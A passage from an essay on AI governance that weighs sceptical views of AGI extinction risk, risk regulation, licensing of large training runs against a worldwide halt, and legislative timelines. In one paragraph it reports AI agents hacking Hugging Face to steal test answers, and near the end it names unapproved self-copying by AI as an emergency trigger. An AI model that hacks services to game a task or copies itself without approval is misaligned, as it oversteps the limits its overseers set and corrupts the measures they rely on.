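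Lewis-Jones proposes a middle course for nuclear weapons, in which the great powers would restore their relations through "common security", meaning that each seeks safety together with its rivals. This would avoid a world authority, but it would not change the position of Brazil and Nigeria. Hobson and Corry's objection is perhaps most useful as a reason to design emergency measures with time limits, published evidence and seats for countries that have no large AI companies.

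### The view that extinction is a myth

Milton Mueller, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied information policy for four decades, thinks no such danger exists. The subtitle of his article *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, calls AGI an "illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance". An earlier version, the Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper* (2024), traces predictions of doom to three mistaken assumptions: that a machine could have one general kind of intelligence like a person's, that it would have human motives such as a wish to survive, and that if it calculated well enough it could control physical resources and social institutions without limit. On this view, preparing for an all-powerful AI takes effort that should go to the harms of particular applications. In a Georgia Tech announcement, Mueller adds that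 computer scientists are often poor judges of a technology's social effects because they concentrate on how it works.

Others have independently reached parts of this conclusion. Bareis and colleagues found many bold claims with little support in the papers they reviewed. They borrow the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's criticism that a writer starts with "if machines could improve themselves" and a few pages later discusses the consequences as though this were established. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, is suspicious because definitions of AGI range from human-level ability to a new form of life. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* notes that the promise of AGI is central to how companies attract investment. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) calls superintelligence a speculative hypothesis amplified by a financial bubble, not "a demonstrated probability".

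The argument over how to define AGI does little to settle whether AI is an emergency. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) disputes a commentary in *Nature* which declared that AGI had already arrived. Both discuss the same language models, and the damage those models can do does not depend on whether they are called AGI.

Mueller's point about human motives has held up less well. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 to steal answers were completing a task in a bad way, which doesn't require a wish to survive. Wiener had worried about roughly this in 1960. Mueller's remaining point, about control over institutions, is still a good one. Taking over a country would require much more than stealing answers, and people who predict extinction have to explain the steps in between.

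The other criticisms have limits too. Investors can pay too much for a technology that works. Bareis and colleagues searched for papers in September 2024, and only in two databases of academic publications, so their review covers neither the newest systems nor much of the safety research that appears elsewhere. Nobody can demonstrate a probability of human extinction by measuring how often it happens, so Hubinger's estimate and Mueller's estimate of roughly zero are both judgements.

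E-International Relations' *Climate Change, Environmental Security Studies and the Morality of Climate Security* uses Floyd's idea of an objective existential threat, which endangers survival whether or not anybody has noticed it. Scientists can support such a claim about the climate with more than a century of measurements, while for AI they have theoretical arguments, laboratory tests and a few incidents. This evidence makes Mueller's confidence look misplaced but still leaves much room for reasonable doubt. People who are unsure therefore have reason to prefer measures that would be worth having even if he is right.

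### Managing a risk

Reporting duties and safety tests are measures of that kind. In *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, Corry argued that governing a risk follows a different logic from security. He was answering writers who thought that risk had simply become the new security, with exceptional measures made permanent and aimed at dangers that might never occur. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use this distinction to recommend that governments manage AI through permanent rules and, in time, treat it as an ordinary subject of policy.

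Such rules would require developers to report what they are training, let outsiders evaluate it, and keep a safety margin, for instance by stopping well short of the point where tests suggest a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A parliament can pass these rules through its normal procedures. Because they aren't directed at an enemy, a rival government can copy them without embarrassment. If the danger turns out to be smaller than people feared, a regulator can relax the rules more easily than a leader can end an emergency on which they have staked their career.

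Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells admit that, under this approach, permanent talk of risk can leave people vaguely anxious all the time and make insecurity seem normal. Hobson and Corry worry that a government that treats every risk as a security matter can extend its controls almost anywhere, because possible future harms are endless, while threats are specific.

A more basic objection is that regulators usually learn from failures. Air travel became safe partly because investigators studied crashes and changed the rules. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money as the one below, but the top rung kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung that is. An inspector who found each rung sound would keep approving the next one, and a safety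 margin would help only if someone knew roughly where the top was.

Supporters of regulation can answer that a regulator doesn't have to wait for an accident. It can require a company to prove that its next system is safe and refuse permission if the proof is weak, as nuclear regulators do with reactors. But if no company could supply that proof, the regulator would in effect halt the industry.

### A licence compared with a worldwide halt

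Suppose the US Congress requires a licence for any training run that uses more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the reporting threshold in Biden's executive order. A company applies, submits the test results for its last model and explains how it will contain the new one. The regulator approves the run, sets conditions or refuses, and the company can appeal to a court.

None of this needs securitisation. Governments already license medicines, airliners and power stations. Legislators who don't believe AI could cause extinction could still vote for the licence because they worry about hackers. Under Floyd's looser standard for democracies, any new law against a threat might count as exceptional, but then so would a great deal of ordinary safety law.

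Suppose that governments want every such run in the world to stop. The United States could stop its own runs by refusing all applications, so even a national halt can come from ordinary politics, just as Germany closed its nuclear power stations under ordinary legislation. A worldwide halt is harder. China would have to stop as well, and each country would have to let foreigners inspect data centres that may also serve its armed forces. Both would need a plan for a third country that carried on.

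| | Licence for large training runs | Worldwide halt |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to agree | One legislature | Every state able to train such models |
| What they give up | Some speed and some secrecy | A possible lead over their rivals |
| Who checks | A national regulator | Foreign or international inspectors |
| What happens to a company or state that refuses | Fines and court orders | Sanctions, or possibly force |
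| Does it need securitisation? | No | Almost certainly |

A government would accept the terms in the right-hand column only if it feared the technology more than being cheated. Macrosecuritisation means persuading several rival governments at once that the technology is the greater danger.

A binding worldwide ban doesn't always require securitisation. The best example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which every country in the United Nations agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Diplomats negotiated it without declaring an emergency, and it included trade restrictions on countries that stayed out. But manufacturers could develop substitutes for those chemicals, and no army expected the chemicals to decide a war. Governments that agreed to halt superintelligence would have no substitute for the power they hoped to gain from it.

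The licence could also end up in the other column. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year (an invented rate), after ten years a company could match today's 10²⁶-operation model with about 10²³ operations. The regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold and monitoring more people. A licence that covers a handful of companies is ordinary regulation, but one that covered every university and rented server would come close to the blanket control that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think probably needs securitisation.

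### Can ordinary rules come in time?

People who agree about how dangerous AI could become may still disagree about emergency measures because they expect the danger at different times. Yearly inspections and a bigger spillway are the right response to a dam that might fail in twenty years, but they are no help if the dam will fail tonight.

Legislation has been slow. The European Commission proposed its AI law in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT came out, but the duties for makers of general-purpose models began to apply only in August 2025. California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill that would have required safety tests and made developers liable for harm. A milder law passed a year later requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Even if the president signed the federal SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of its measures would not start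 until the middle of 2028. That would be barely in time if the danger comes at the end of the decade, as Coxon says AI developers expect, and too late if Aschenbrenner's timetable was right.

OpenAI's engineers put new safeguards in place within weeks of the company's September 2026 incident, and a regulator could require every large developer to do the same. Most of the delay in acting seems to come from giving someone outside the companies the authority to order a stop.

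Emergency politics can be quick within one country, as Covid spending showed, but between countries it has been slower than ordinary lawmaking. Eleven years passed between the researchers' call for a ban on autonomous weapons and the agreement just to start writing rules. The treaty banning biological weapons took about four years, even though the United States had already decided it didn't need the weapons. A short deadline therefore makes a worldwide halt harder to get, even though it is also a reason to want one.

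Even people who think a halt will be necessary have reason to start with licences. Inspectors could not enforce a halt without knowing where the large data centres are and what runs in them, and a licensing office would collect that information. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* describes how the atomic bomb became locked in, which is another reason to begin early. The risk is that governments would treat licensing as sufficient, as many did with testing institutes after 2023.

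Floyd argues that emergency measures become a duty only after milder ones have demonstrably failed. The United States has not reached that point, because it has not yet tried licensing the largest training runs. The events of 2025 and 2026 are better evidence that legislators were slow to act than that ordinary law cannot work. But Floyd's rule suits this danger badly, because the catastrophe itself might be what shows that milder measures have failed. Governments could address this by agreeing beforehand on lesser events that would trigger emergency measures. The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 had already suggested one, an AI system copying or improving itself without human approval.
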